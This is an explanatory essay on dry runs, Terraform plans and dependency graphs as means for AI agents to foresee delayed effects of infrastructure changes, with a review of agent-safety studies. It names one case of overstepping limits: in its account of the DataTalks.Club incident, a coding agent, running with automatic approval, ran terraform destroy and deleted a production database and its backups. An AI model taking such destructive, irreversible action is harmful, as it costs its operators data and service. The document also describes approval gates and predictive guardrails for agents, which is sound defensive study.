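A dry run is more informative when it lists the objects that would be affected. For example, rsync copies files from one folder to another and, with its `--delete` option, removes files from the destination that are missing from the source. If someone mistypes the source as an empty folder, the dry run lists every file in the destination as a deletion.

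A dry run can list the files a command would delete without showing what uses them. For example, `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that Git would delete from a project. Suppose the list includes a file of passwords that a web server read when it started and won't need again until it restarts. If the agent deletes the file, the website keeps working until someone restarts the server three weeks later, and then it fails.

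### Validation without saving

When someone asks to change an object, Kubernetes checks the sender's permission, runs admission controllers (programs that check requests and may modify them), fills in default values, validates the result and stores it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a server-side dry run performs every step except storage. It returns the object that Kubernetes would have stored, although generated values such as unique identifiers will probably differ in the real request.

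Companies can add their own admission controllers, and some have side effects, such as updating a record elsewhere. Kubernetes rejects a dry run that would trigger such a controller unless the controller's owner has declared that it handles dry runs safely. A dry run can therefore be rejected even when the real request would succeed.

Kubernetes' command-line tool also has a client-side dry run (`--dry-run=client`), which only prints the object it would send, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018). Only the server-side version (`--dry-run=server`) tests the request against the cluster's rules.

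Even in a server-side dry run, controllers don't bring the system into line with the request, no programs start, and Kubernetes contacts no external systems, according to the documentation of Knative, which runs web services on Kubernetes. A request that names a nonexistent program image can therefore pass the dry run and fail later, when Kubernetes tries to download the image.

Dry runs of deletions have a similar gap. Kubernetes first marks the object with a deletion time. The object may have a list of "finalizers", which names controllers that must clean up before it is removed. They can do this at any time and in any order, and the clean-up may include deleting storage outside the cluster. Kubernetes removes the object once they have all finished. A dry run never saves the deletion time, so the clean-up doesn't start and the reply doesn't describe it. But the agent can read the list of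 finalizers before deleting the object and find out what each controller does.

A dry run in Kubernetes requires the same permission as the real change, so an operator who wants an agent to preview changes must also let it make them. Azure's preview normally has the same requirement, but newer versions of its command-line tool have a setting that checks only for read permission on each resource.

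### Running a change and undoing it

A database transaction can give a more realistic preview, because the database makes the change and then reverses it. In PostgreSQL, an agent can start a transaction, run a deletion, read how many rows it removed and roll the transaction back. If the agent expected to delete 400 rows and the count is 40,000, the condition in the command is wrong. The trial also runs any triggers, which are stored programs that the database starts when data changes.

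When an agent tests a change by running it in a transaction and rolling it back, other users who want to change the same rows must wait until the rollback, so a trial on a busy table can cause an outage. The rollback also can't recall an email that a trigger has caused another program to send. The database checks some rules only when a transaction commits, so a trial that ends in a rollback never tests them.

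A trial run that is rolled back also misses delayed effects. If an agent deletes rows from a table in a trial at 15:00 and then rolls the deletion back, the rows are restored long before a nightly job exports the table at 2:00, so the trial doesn't show how the deletion would affect the export.

### How Terraform builds a plan

Terraform users describe the servers, databases and networks they want in text files called the configuration. Terraform also keeps a state file, which records the real resources it manages. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, from the company that makes Terraform, describes three steps:

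1. **Refresh.** Terraform reads the current settings of the resources in its state file from the service that hosts them, so that its record is up to date.
2. **Comparison.** It compares the configuration with this record.
3. **Proposal.** It lists the actions that would make the real resources match the configuration.

The plan marks each action with a symbol. In an example from KodeKloud, a training company, `+` means create, `~` means update in place, `-` means destroy, and `-/+` means destroy and then create a replacement. A provider, Terraform's plug-in for a particular service, identifies which settings can't change in place. Values the service will choose later, such as a new server's address, appear as "known after apply".

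Suppose a company decides to encrypt its orders database, and an engineer changes one word in the configuration. An invented and shortened plan might look like this:

```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ endpoint          = "orders-db-1:5432" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (38 unchanged attributes hidden)
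    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

AWS can't turn on encryption for an existing database of this kind, so Terraform would destroy the database and create another. The new database would be empty, because Terraform doesn't copy the rows. The plan doesn't show this. Its last line counts the replacement as one addition and one destruction, so an engineer who skims it for changes will see "0 to change".

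In CloudFormation, AWS's equivalent of Terraform, the preview is called a change set. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* states that a change set checks for common problems, such as exceeding a quota, but doesn't guarantee that the update will succeed. Some failures appear only while CloudFormation is making the changes.

Azure's preview can report changes that won't happen and omit ones that will. According to Microsoft's *Bicep What-If*, the preview may list a property as deleted when the deployment will give it a default value. Sometimes the preview can't analyse a group of resources and leaves the whole group out. Versions of the command-line tool before 2.75.0 do this without a warning.

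The label "Ignore" in Azure's preview is also ambiguous. It normally means that a resource isn't in the deployment file and won't change. But the preview stops expanding nested templates after 500 templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes, and then marks the remaining resources "Ignore" too. An agent that assumes every resource marked "Ignore" will stay the same could miss a change in a large deployment.

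### Why the preview stops at the first change

Dry runs and plan diffs show how one program would respond to one request. Most delayed effects come from other programs that read the changed system later, on their own schedules. To predict those effects, a preview would have to account for which programs those are, what they do with the data and when they next run. Terraform's state file contains none of this unless Terraform also manages those programs, and even then it records their settings rather than their behaviour.

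Suppose the engineer applies the plan for the orders database at 15:00 on a Tuesday, and a colleague then copies only the current year's orders into the new database. The plan does not show the colleague's later step.

| Mechanism | Possible delayed effect | What the plan shows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Cached copy | Some programs keep using the old database's address until their copy expires | The address may change |
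| Nightly job | At 2:00 on Wednesday, an export sends the accountants an incomplete file | Nothing |
| Retention clock | The last backup with the older orders expires some weeks later | At most, how long the database keeps backups |
| Queue | Waiting refund requests fail because they refer to older orders | Nothing |
| Downstream consumer | The quarterly report shows a false fall in sales to long-standing customers | Nothing |

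The plan shows more when the change is to one of these mechanisms. If Terraform manages a DNS record, the plan for lowering its TTL shows the old and new values. It doesn't show that resolvers may keep using the old TTL for another day. The plan for shortening the retention period of BigQuery partitions shows the old and new limits, but not how many partitions will expire immediately.

Engineers who make a change through such a tool can also miss a warning that the service displays elsewhere, as Slack's engineers did when they removed their DNSSEC keys through Terraform.

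A preview is still a useful place to start looking for delayed effects, because it lists the objects that will change. Once the plan shows that Terraform will replace `orders`, the agent can search for that name in scheduled commands, query logs and the settings of other programs. Indirect dependencies are harder to find this way, and the agent may need a dependency graph to trace them.

### Between the plan and the action

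A correct plan can go out of date before anyone applies it. When teams review a proposed Terraform change, they often attach a speculative plan, which is one that hasn't been saved for later use. The system may change during the review, so HashiCorp advises checking the final plan again before applying it.

An engineer can save a Terraform plan to a file and apply exactly that plan. Terraform rejects the plan if another Terraform run has changed the state file since then. It may not detect a change someone made directly on AWS's website, because such a change doesn't alter the state file. The saved plan also contains passwords and other sensitive values in readable form, so it needs protection.

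Rejecting every out-of-date plan blocks safe actions, because many of the changes that make a plan out of date are harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to put a tested data snapshot into use. A version check blocks the action even if the only change since the agent read the snapshot is an auditor's note. A conditional write that requires the snapshot to still be valid would allow the action, but it protects only against the problems its condition covers.

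### False plans from wrong information

A plan diff is only as accurate as the record it starts from. If the state file is missing, Terraform has no record of existing resources and proposes to create everything in the configuration. The plan looks normal and contains no error message, and every line follows correctly from an empty record.

A wrong setting can have a similar effect. In HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state*, the reader simulates a common mistake by changing the AWS region in the configuration. Terraform then looks for an existing server in the wrong region and can treat it as deleted. Engineers can also skip the refresh to save time, but HashiCorp warns that this can make the plan incomplete or incorrect.

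CloudFormation's ordinary change sets have this weakness by design. They compare the new template, a file that describes the resources, with the previous template, not with the resources themselves. Suppose the template gives a server 2 gigabytes of memory, and an engineer raises this to 8 by hand during an emergency. A week later, a colleague changes the template's value to 4. The change set shows an increase from 2 to 4, but applying it cuts the server's memory from 8 to 4, and the server may run out of memory at the next busy period.

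In November 2025, AWS announced a second type of change set that also reads the live settings (AWS, 2025). It would show the cut from 8 to 4 before anyone made it. According to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*, this type still uses the previous template's values for passwords and some resource types. Applying the change set also reverses manual changes to other resources in the same group, even if nobody edited their part of the template, so engineers need to read the whole list of changes.

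### A production database deleted through Terraform

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the systems behind DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. He was using the agent to move a different website to AWS. The agent had recommended keeping the two projects separate, but he put them in the same Terraform configuration to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

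1. **The missing record.** At about 10 pm, the agent ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform began to create everything again.
2. **The first warning.** Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. **The clean-up.** He asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, which it began to do through AWS's command-line tool.
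4. **The old record.** Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it, and the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. **The deletion.** The agent proposed using `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to remove the duplicates. This seemed reasonable to Grigorev, so he let it continue. But the state file now listed the production systems, and Terraform destroyed them at about 11 pm.

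The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the automated database backups. AWS's support staff found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a significant loss of data but doesn't mention the recovery.

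Terraform's preview could have prevented the deletion. The plan to create everything was wrong, but its length alerted Grigorev to the problem. A plan for the `destroy` command would have been accurate and listed the production database by name. Terraform normally waits for approval before destroying anything, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, based on an interview with him, lists another cause, a mode that lets the agent act without asking for permission.

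The loss of the backups would have been harder to foresee from a plan, because Terraform doesn't list automated backups as separate resources. The plan would probably have shown only a setting that controls whether they are kept when the database is deleted. For Grigorev, the deletion of the database was *readable now*, but the existence of the copy that saved it was *held by others*.

Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. The agent may still help write a plan, but Grigorev reads it and runs the commands himself.

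### Do previews make agents safer?

There is little direct evidence on how previews change the behaviour of language-model agents. No published study appears to have given Terraform plans or dry-run results to some agents but not to others and compared the delayed harm each group caused. Recent research has tested related safeguards, mostly on effects that appear as soon as a command runs.

The closest to a dry run is Caper, a system for coding agents that *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Caper handles each command as follows:

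1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container and records which programs start, which files change and which network requests occur. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. An approver reads a short report of these effects and decides whether the user's task permits them.
4. If the approver agrees, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper discards the container and starts a fresh one from the snapshot.

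An approved command runs only once, so nothing can change between the preview and the action, as it can with an out-of-date Terraform plan. But restoring a snapshot can't undo a network request that has reached another system. The report also covers only what happens while the command runs. If a command adds a nightly deletion to a crontab, the report can show the change to the crontab but not the deletion, which won't happen until that night.

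*Cordon* (2026) points out that an early approval check can stop an effect before it does damage, while a later one can cover more of what the agent has done but may come too late to stop an irreversible step. Cordon therefore groups all of an agent's changes during a task into one transaction and holds back irreversible effects until the end. This would help if an agent deleted an old file before finding that it couldn't create the new one.

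Another approach is to test a plan in simulation first. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model tries out a series of simulated tool calls, and an agent with real tools then follows the plan that succeeded. Another language model writes many of the simulated replies, based on the tool's description and the current state of the task. The simulation would probably leave out a company's nightly export, because a tool's description rarely mentions the jobs that later read the tool's results.

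Simpler checks can catch invalid commands before they run. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested one such check on 9,930 shell commands for 482 tools. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. If an agent wrote 1,000 commands and 50 were invalid, the check would reject about 48 of those and 95 valid ones, so about two in three rejections would be wrong.

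Checking just the command's syntax and whether the program exists produced no false alarms but caught only half of the errors. None of these checks would have stopped `terraform destroy`, because it was a valid command.

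## Can a dependency graph find the remaining effects and date them?

A plan diff lists what will change. A dependency graph maps which components or datasets rely on which others, so it can show what else the change may affect. If the graph also includes when jobs run, an agent can calculate when each effect will appear. Both results depend on how complete the graph is, and infrequent jobs, which cause some of the longest delays, are the most likely to be missing.

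### Searching outwards from the change

Each item in the graph is something like a table, file, program or server. An edge joins two items if one uses the other. To find what a change may affect, the agent follows the "is used by" edges:

1. Put the changed item on a list.
2. Add everything that uses an item on the list.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.

Suppose an export and a dashboard read the orders table, and a report reads the export. A search starting from the table adds the export and the dashboard in the first round and the report in the second. Following the edges the other way would list what the table relies on, such as its disk.

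Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, use this search to decide which earlier test results a code change has made out of date. They prove that the search finds exactly those results if the graph is complete. On five public code repositories, checking only the changed modules missed 23% to 68% of the results that needed checking again. An edit can add or remove edges, so an agent should search the graphs from both before and after the change.

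Language models do this search less reliably than an ordinary program. *DW-Bench* (Ahmed and Sakar, 2026) tested three models on 1,046 questions about the structure of five databases. Models with search tools answered 87–90% of all questions correctly, but only about 12% of those that combined two kinds of edge. To answer these, a model had to list every table calculated from a changed table, plus every table linked to those by a foreign key (a column whose values must match rows in another table).

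When the researchers gave the models the output of a correct search, scores rose to at least 99.5%. The models are no longer current, and those with search tools could call them only three times per question. Even so, an agent would do better to run one program that completes the whole search than to combine partial searches itself.

### Where the edges come from

Engineers declare some dependencies. A build file lists the libraries that go into a program, a foreign key links two tables, and a Kubernetes object can name its owner. These declarations are usually accurate when software enforces them, but they cover only certain relationships. For example, a foreign key doesn't show which reports read the two tables.

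Declarations can also include programs that nobody runs. According to Norman (2023), Google's Sensenmann project has used the company's build files to find and delete nearly 5% of its C++ code. The build files show which libraries aren't part of any program, but not whether anyone still runs a program written for a single data migration.

A parser finds dependencies by reading code without running it. For SQL, the language of database queries, these dependencies are called data lineage. Table lineage lists the tables that contribute to a query's output, and column lineage lists the columns that can affect each output column. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) includes columns that a query uses only to select or match rows, because changing them can also alter the output.

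In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a shop plans to change the `page` column in a table of website visits. Three stored queries depend on this table, and 12 of their output columns could change. An existing parser, SQLLineage, wrongly added four columns and missed others, partly because one query used an asterisk to request every column instead of naming them. OpenAI's GPT-4o found the three columns that contain page values but missed those affected only through matching conditions. Zhang and colleagues show that their tool handles this example, but they don't measure its accuracy on a larger set of queries.

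*Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models trace columns to their sources. Experts traced the origin of 1,700 output columns in 50 scripts that Microsoft uses, written in SQL, Python and C#. A model's answer scored zero if its source columns weren't exactly right, and otherwise up to 1 depending on the remaining details. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.418 with instructions alone and 0.767 with an example that included an expert's reasoning. Scores generally fell as scripts became more complex. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to write the examples.

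Parsing queries as they run avoids relying on an agent's own account of what it read. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) tested this with a parser between an agent and a database. The test had only nine exchanges, and it is unclear how well the method handles views, stored procedures and renamed columns.

Parsing can also pick up code that no longer runs. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the published code of the social network's recommendation system, which still contained three pipelines from 2023 after a 2025 update. The researchers checked which code a current pipeline could reach, and without that check they would have reported on mechanisms that X no longer uses.

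Some dependencies don't appear in code, such as a contract that promises customers a delivery time set in a configuration file. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (Seedat, 2026) therefore proposes combining the graph with a search for text of similar meaning.

Query logs and traces record what programs did. Tracing passes an identifier with each request from program to program so that engineers can reconstruct its route. If a program queues work without the identifier, the work continues but the trace breaks. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one such break in 673 of 1,133 services at a major video platform. Traces therefore tend to miss queued work, which is a common source of delayed effects.

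A call without a parent request may indicate a break in the trace, but a job on a timer looks the same. Of 1,088 such calls that Dang and colleagues inspected, 53.3% didn't come from a user's request or were deliberately separate from one, and 15.6% had lost their identifier. *Complexity at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier finding that missing data is very common in the call records Alibaba released.

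| Source of edges | What it may wrongly include | What it may omit |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Programs that nobody runs | Consumers that nobody declared |
| Parsed code and SQL | Old code that nothing reaches | Names that a program assembles while running; code the agent can't read |
| Traces and query logs | Consumers that have since stopped | Infrequent jobs; work passed through queues |

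Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes a graph that combines several of these sources, adding information from operational logs to compiler output. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) explains that the company's clean-up system keeps data if any code refers to it or production programs read it. Engineers often find unused data that the system has marked as used, for example because an old debugging script mentions it. They rarely find the opposite error, although Meta gives no rates. This balance is sensible because keeping unused data only delays a clean-up, while deleting data in use can cause permanent loss.

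### Adding times to the graph

Calculating when an effect will arrive is like planning a journey by public transport. *Efficient Algorithms for Earliest and Fastest Paths in Public Transport Networks* (2024) describes each connection by its start, destination, departure time and duration. A passenger can transfer only to a connection that leaves after they arrive. For scheduled jobs, each run is a connection. If an export reads the orders table at 02:00 and takes 20 minutes, the effects of a change that are already in the table reach the export file at 02:20.

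The connection-scan algorithm, as described in *GPU Algorithm for Earliest Arrival Time Problem in Public Transport Networks* (2019), can be adapted to jobs as follows:

1. Set the changed item's arrival time to the time of the change. Set every other item's to infinity, which means "not reached".
2. List all future runs in order of their start times.
3. For each run, check whether the effect has reached the run's input by the time it starts. If so, the effect reaches the output when the run finishes. Record this time if it is earlier than the one already recorded.
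4. After the last run, read off the earliest arrival time for each item.

The algorithm goes through the list only once, so it is practical even for many thousands of runs. But the list has to extend far enough into the future. If it covers only the next month, the algorithm can't find a failure in a quarterly job that runs after that.

When a delay can vary, the agent can find the earliest and latest times an effect could first appear by running the calculation with the shortest possible delays and again with the longest. Suppose an agent changes a database's address at 01:30, and cached copies of the old address last up to an hour. The 02:00 export may use either address, so it could first read the new database that day or the next, and an hour of uncertainty about the cache becomes 24 hours of uncertainty about the effect. If the agent makes the change at 15:00 instead, every cached copy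 expires before the export runs, and both calculations give the same time.

If the agent knows how often jobs run but not when, it can still calculate an upper limit on the delay by adding the jobs' intervals and run times. For a nightly export that takes 20 minutes and a weekly report that takes 10, the limit is 24 hours + 20 minutes + 7 days + 10 minutes, or 8 days and 30 minutes. *Estimating Latencies of Task Sequences in Multi-Core Automotive ECUs* (2018) gives a similar limit for car computers, which includes the longest gap between two runs of a chain's first task.

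Using the longest run times doesn't always give the latest arrival when jobs share a machine. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) warns that speeding up one task can delay the results of an unrelated chain. Suppose a weekly report can't start until another job finishes at 02:30, by which time the new export is ready. If someone makes that job faster, the report may start at 02:10 and read the old export, so changes in the new export don't appear in the report until the following week.

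### A retired database host

Suppose a company has moved its database to a new host but overlooked two tables. One, `regions`, supplies sales regions to a nightly export. The other, `warranties`, is used only by a quarterly job that estimates the cost of future warranty claims. At 15:00 on Tuesday 1 September 2026, an agent points the database's DNS name to the new host, shuts down the old one and deletes its disk. The company keeps the last backup for 30 days.

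The agent can read all the times it needs from the DNS record, the job schedules and the backup settings. The last column of the table shows how much longer the backup will exist after each effect appears.

| Item | Timing rule | Effect | Time after the change | Time left to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Cached addresses last up to 1 hour | Some connections fail until 16:00 at the latest | 0 to 1 hour | About 30 days |
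| Export | Every night at 02:00 | Fails on Wednesday 2 September because `regions` is missing | 11 hours | 29 days 13 hours |
| Sales report | Every Monday at 06:00 | Shows no sales since early Tuesday | 5 days 15 hours | 24 days 9 hours |
| Last backup | Kept for 30 days | Deleted on Thursday 1 October at 15:00 | 30 days | None |
| Warranty job | Every quarter, next on 16 October at 15:00 | Fails because `warranties` is missing | 45 days | 15 days too late |

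The website recovers within an hour, so the move appears to have worked. The export logs an error that nobody reads. On Monday, managers notice that the report has no recent sales, and an engineer restores `regions` from the backup. Nobody checks for other missing tables. When the warranty job fails on 16 October, the last copy of `warranties` has been gone for 15 days.

The backup needs its own entry in the graph, although it doesn't consume the data. Without that entry, the search would still find the 16 October failure but wouldn't show that it comes too late to repair.

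An agent can also work backwards from a deadline. *Efficient Processing of Reachability and Time-Based Path Queries in a Temporal Graph* (2016) notes that finding the latest departure is symmetrical to finding the earliest arrival. If restoring a table takes four hours and has to finish before the backup is deleted, someone must start by 11:00 on 1 October. A simpler precaution is to keep the backup until the warranty job has succeeded.

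### Jobs that a short log misses

The agent could have found the warranty job by searching scheduled scripts for the names of the tables on the old host. A query log for the previous 14 days wouldn't have shown it, because the job last ran on 16 July, 47 days before the change.

If a job runs every P days and the log covers the last W days, the probability that the job appears is W/P, or 100% if W is at least P. This assumes that the agent has no information about when the job runs. A 14-day log therefore has a 14/30, or about 47%, chance of including a job that runs every 30 days. The chance is about 15% for a job that runs every 92 days and about 4% for a yearly job.

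The risk of missing at least one job grows with the number of jobs. If five jobs run every 30 days on unrelated dates, a 14-day log shows all five only about 2% of the time. Real monthly jobs often run around the end of the month, so a log from the 5th to the 18th could miss nearly all of them. Sampling makes traces even less reliable. If a tracing system keeps 1% of requests and a monthly job makes one request per run, the chance of seeing that request in 14 days is about 0.5%.

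Blocking access before deleting data can reveal consumers that are missing from the records. Meta blocks all reads and writes for a set period, then deletes the data if no problem appears. But a block also catches only consumers that run while it is in place, so it would need to last 92 days to be certain of catching a quarterly job. In the example, the agent could have shut down the old host but kept its disk until after 16 October.

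### Ranking a long list of effects

A complete search may return more items than anyone can check. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) gives a formula for the average number of items affected, if each item is equally likely to be the one that changes:

average = 1 + R/n

Here n is the number of items, and R is the number of ordered pairs in which a change to the first item can reach the second. The 1 counts the changed item itself. The average is 10.5 for a single chain of 20 items, but only 3 if the same items form four separate chains of five.

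Across the real repositories in *Assay*, following every dependency marked between 7.9% and 81.9% of earlier results for rechecking. In FastAPI, a framework for building web services, a search from the main package returns 171 of the 195 modules because they all depend on it.

Counting only items within k steps of an edit, as *Blast Radius* (2026) does, shortens the list but can exclude important effects. In *DW-Bench*, 45% of the questions extended beyond a three-step limit. The number of steps is also a poor guide to delay. The warranty job is one step from its table, but it fails long after the sales report, which is two steps from `regions`.

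Ranking by reach puts the most heavily used services first. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) scores a simulated action by multiplying each service's share of traffic by the fraction of the simulated period during which it performs badly, then adding the products. A service with a 0.9 share of traffic that performs badly for a tenth of the period adds 0.09. The warranty job would add nothing in any simulation shorter than 45 days, because it would not yet have failed.

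A single score can also hide whether an action is reversible. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares restarting a database with clearing a cache. Both might have a 70% chance of fixing a fault, but the restart affects more services and is harder to undo. The paper's system therefore sets separate limits for reach, reversibility and uncertainty, and rejects an action that exceeds any of them.

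In tests, this system had a false-remediation rate (repairs that failed or made matters worse) of 11.2%, compared with 15.2% for a version with one combined score. It also referred more than twice as many decisions to people, which may explain part of the difference. The system learned to estimate reach from changes that appeared within 60 seconds, so it can't be expected to predict delayed effects.

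Some evidence suggests that a short, ranked list helps a coding agent. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gave an agent a map of the tests most closely connected to each file, with at most 50 tests selected by default. The agent's changes broke 1.82% of previously passing tests, down from 6.08%. However, the agent also produced fewer changes, and the share of changes that broke at least one test rose slightly, from 30.2% to 33.3%. The list seems to have prevented large failures more than small ones. The experiment covered only tests that the agent could run immediately.

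It is better to rank delayed effects by the time left to repair them than by their reach, and to use reach to order those with similar deadlines. In the retired-host example, ranking by traffic would put the website first and the warranty job last. Ranking by time left reverses this order, so the warranty job, the only permanent loss, comes first.

### Starting the search from a plan diff

The search can start from the changes in a plan diff and follow the graph to the items that depend on them. In the example, a Terraform plan would show two starting points, the changed DNS record and the deleted host. The graph needs edges from the host to the tables stored on it, or the search won't reach the jobs that read those tables.

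Changes in a plan may happen at different times. *Beer Path Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2025) describes an algorithm that gives each starting point its own start time and still needs only one pass through the connections. Suppose the agent changes the DNS record on Tuesday but keeps the old host until Thursday. Programs that use the DNS name are affected first, while a program that uses the host's numeric address works until Thursday. If the export fails on Wednesday, an engineer can point the DNS name back to the old host.

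The agent also has to match names between systems. The same database might appear as `aws_db_instance.orders` in Terraform, `orders-db` in a script, and only a number in a connection log. If the agent searches for the wrong name, it may find no consumers and conclude that the change is safe. It can guard against this by first checking that the search finds a known consumer, such as the website.

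## How well do language-model agents foresee delayed effects?

Read-only checks and dependency graphs help only if an agent uses them and acts on the results. In the earlier example, an agent is about to correct misdated events that a job would delete on Saturday. The agent may predict from general knowledge that a clean-up job exists, think to read the job schedule, and change its plan once it has found the job. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. Recent studies test parts of each, though most of the effects they score are immediate or only a few steps away.

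### Predicting what a query will match

*MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict an immediate effect, namely which records a database query matches. MongoDB, a widely used database, stores records as documents with named fields. A query uses a filter to select documents. A deletion can use the same filter, so a model that misreads it may delete the wrong records.

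Each of the benchmark's 300 questions shows a filter and a small collection of documents, about eight on average. The model must list exactly the documents that match, and a real MongoDB server supplies the correct answer. Every question combines three or four documented pitfalls. For example, the filter `{f: {$gt: null}}` looks like a request for every document in which `f` has a value, but it matches nothing.

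| Model | From knowledge alone | With a sheet of the relevant rules | With a tool that runs the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 72.3% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 95.3% | 92.1% |

Three of the models also wrote the questions, and they wrongly predicted the results of 10% to 31% of their own queries. A model's ability to write a query is therefore weak evidence that it can predict what the query will do. The wrong answers were usually close. Gemini predicted the outcome correctly for 92% of individual documents, so it typically got only one or two wrong per query, but one error is enough to cause a silent loss.

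When GPT-5.5 was wrong, it usually listed too many documents, which would cause a false alarm before a deletion. Claude Opus 4.8 more often listed too few, so it would have underestimated how much a deletion would remove.

Gemini had the lowest score with the tool, mainly because it sometimes changed the query before running it. On 28% of the questions, none of the queries it ran passed a check against the original, and it got about a quarter of these questions wrong. In one case it put quotation marks around `v.0`, which refers to the first item in a list called `v`, so the database correctly searched for a field with that literal name. Gemini made eight more tool calls and still gave the wrong answer.

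The models ran at different levels of reasoning effort, so the ranking may partly reflect effort. The companies have since released newer models. The scores are best treated as an upper limit on how well the models foresee delayed effects, because an agent that can't tell which rows a command will delete can't predict how the missing rows will affect a report next month.

### Simulating outcomes before acting

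Some agents try to look further ahead with a world model, a program (often itself a language model) that predicts a system's next state from its current state and a proposed action. The agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and a judge picks the best.

| Study | How far ahead it looks | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* | Up to three steps | Whether the agent completes its task |
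| *SafePred* | The next state, plus one general summary of later risks | Whether the agent behaves safely and completes its task |
| *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* | Up to six actions, counting the current one | Whether a predicted risk appears at that action |

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, removed prediction errors by showing the judge the actual results of each proposed action. They saved the state of a virtual computer, tried each action, took screenshots of the results and restored the saved state. With step-by-step instructions for the task, one model completed 57.4% of tasks without these screenshots and 58.0% with three steps of them, which was not a significant difference. Without instructions, two steps of screenshots raised its success rate from 47.4% to 50.6%.

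In these tests, accurate previews of the future changed very little. An analysis of 2,116 failures suggests why. The most common cause was that the agent misjudged whether the task was complete, even when it was shown the true future. All the models came from one family, Qwen, so stronger ones may do better. But the result is relevant to the open question of whether an accurate plan diff would make an agent safer.

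*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses delayed harm more directly. In one example, an agent gets a project running by upgrading the computer's main copy of Python, but the upgrade breaks package managers and services that need the old version. SafePred uses a language model to predict both the next screen and any later risk, and blocks actions that break a safety policy. It avoids simulating many steps because errors build up. Its reported safety score of more than 97.6% is weak evidence about delayed effects, because the study classifies every attack in one of its two benchmarks as a short-term risk.

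Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, scored predictions beyond the next observation. Using recorded runs of office-style digital tasks and household tasks, they asked seven models whether a later action in each run would be risky. Predictions were much less reliable for actions further ahead. Overall accuracy hid many of the misses because most actions are safe. If 90 of 100 actions are safe, a model that never predicts a risk is right 90% of the time but misses all 10 risky actions.

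Zhao and colleagues also gave agents predictions while they worked. On the digital tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score was 76.8 without predictions, 73.4 when it could consult them, and 85.1 when a predicted risk blocked the action until the agent revised it. Across the models tested, blocking used about six times as many tokens. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come simply from making the agent reconsider.

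Six actions may also take an agent only a minute, while the nightly export that reads its changes is still hours away. Simulation has a further weakness when other people affect the outcome. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that plans in the board game Diplomacy looked more successful when simulated by a language model that didn't know the other players' moves than they were in the real game. An agent that can't see who reads its data is in a similar position.

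### Thinking to look

An agent may not use a helpful check even when one is available. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the option of simulating an action before taking it. In the games, navigation and robot-control tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were reliable.

Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. Within OpenAI's GPT series, larger models used it less than smaller ones, apparently because they relied on their own reasoning instead. When models did simulate, they misused the results about 15% of the time. Most models, though not the GPT-5 models, did slightly worse on the interactive tasks when the simulator was available. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

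Zhao and colleagues found that newer models also tended not to consult predictions when doing so was optional. GPT-5.6 Terra consulted them 25% of the time on digital tasks and never on household tasks. After consulting a prediction on the digital tasks, the four models tested changed their action about nine times in ten, but the change seldom made the action safer.

None of these studies measures whether an agent looks for scheduled jobs, retention rules or remaining cache lifetimes before it acts, or whether it can work out when an effect will appear. A simulator predicts what happens next, but the agent correcting event dates needs to find out what else runs on the table and when.

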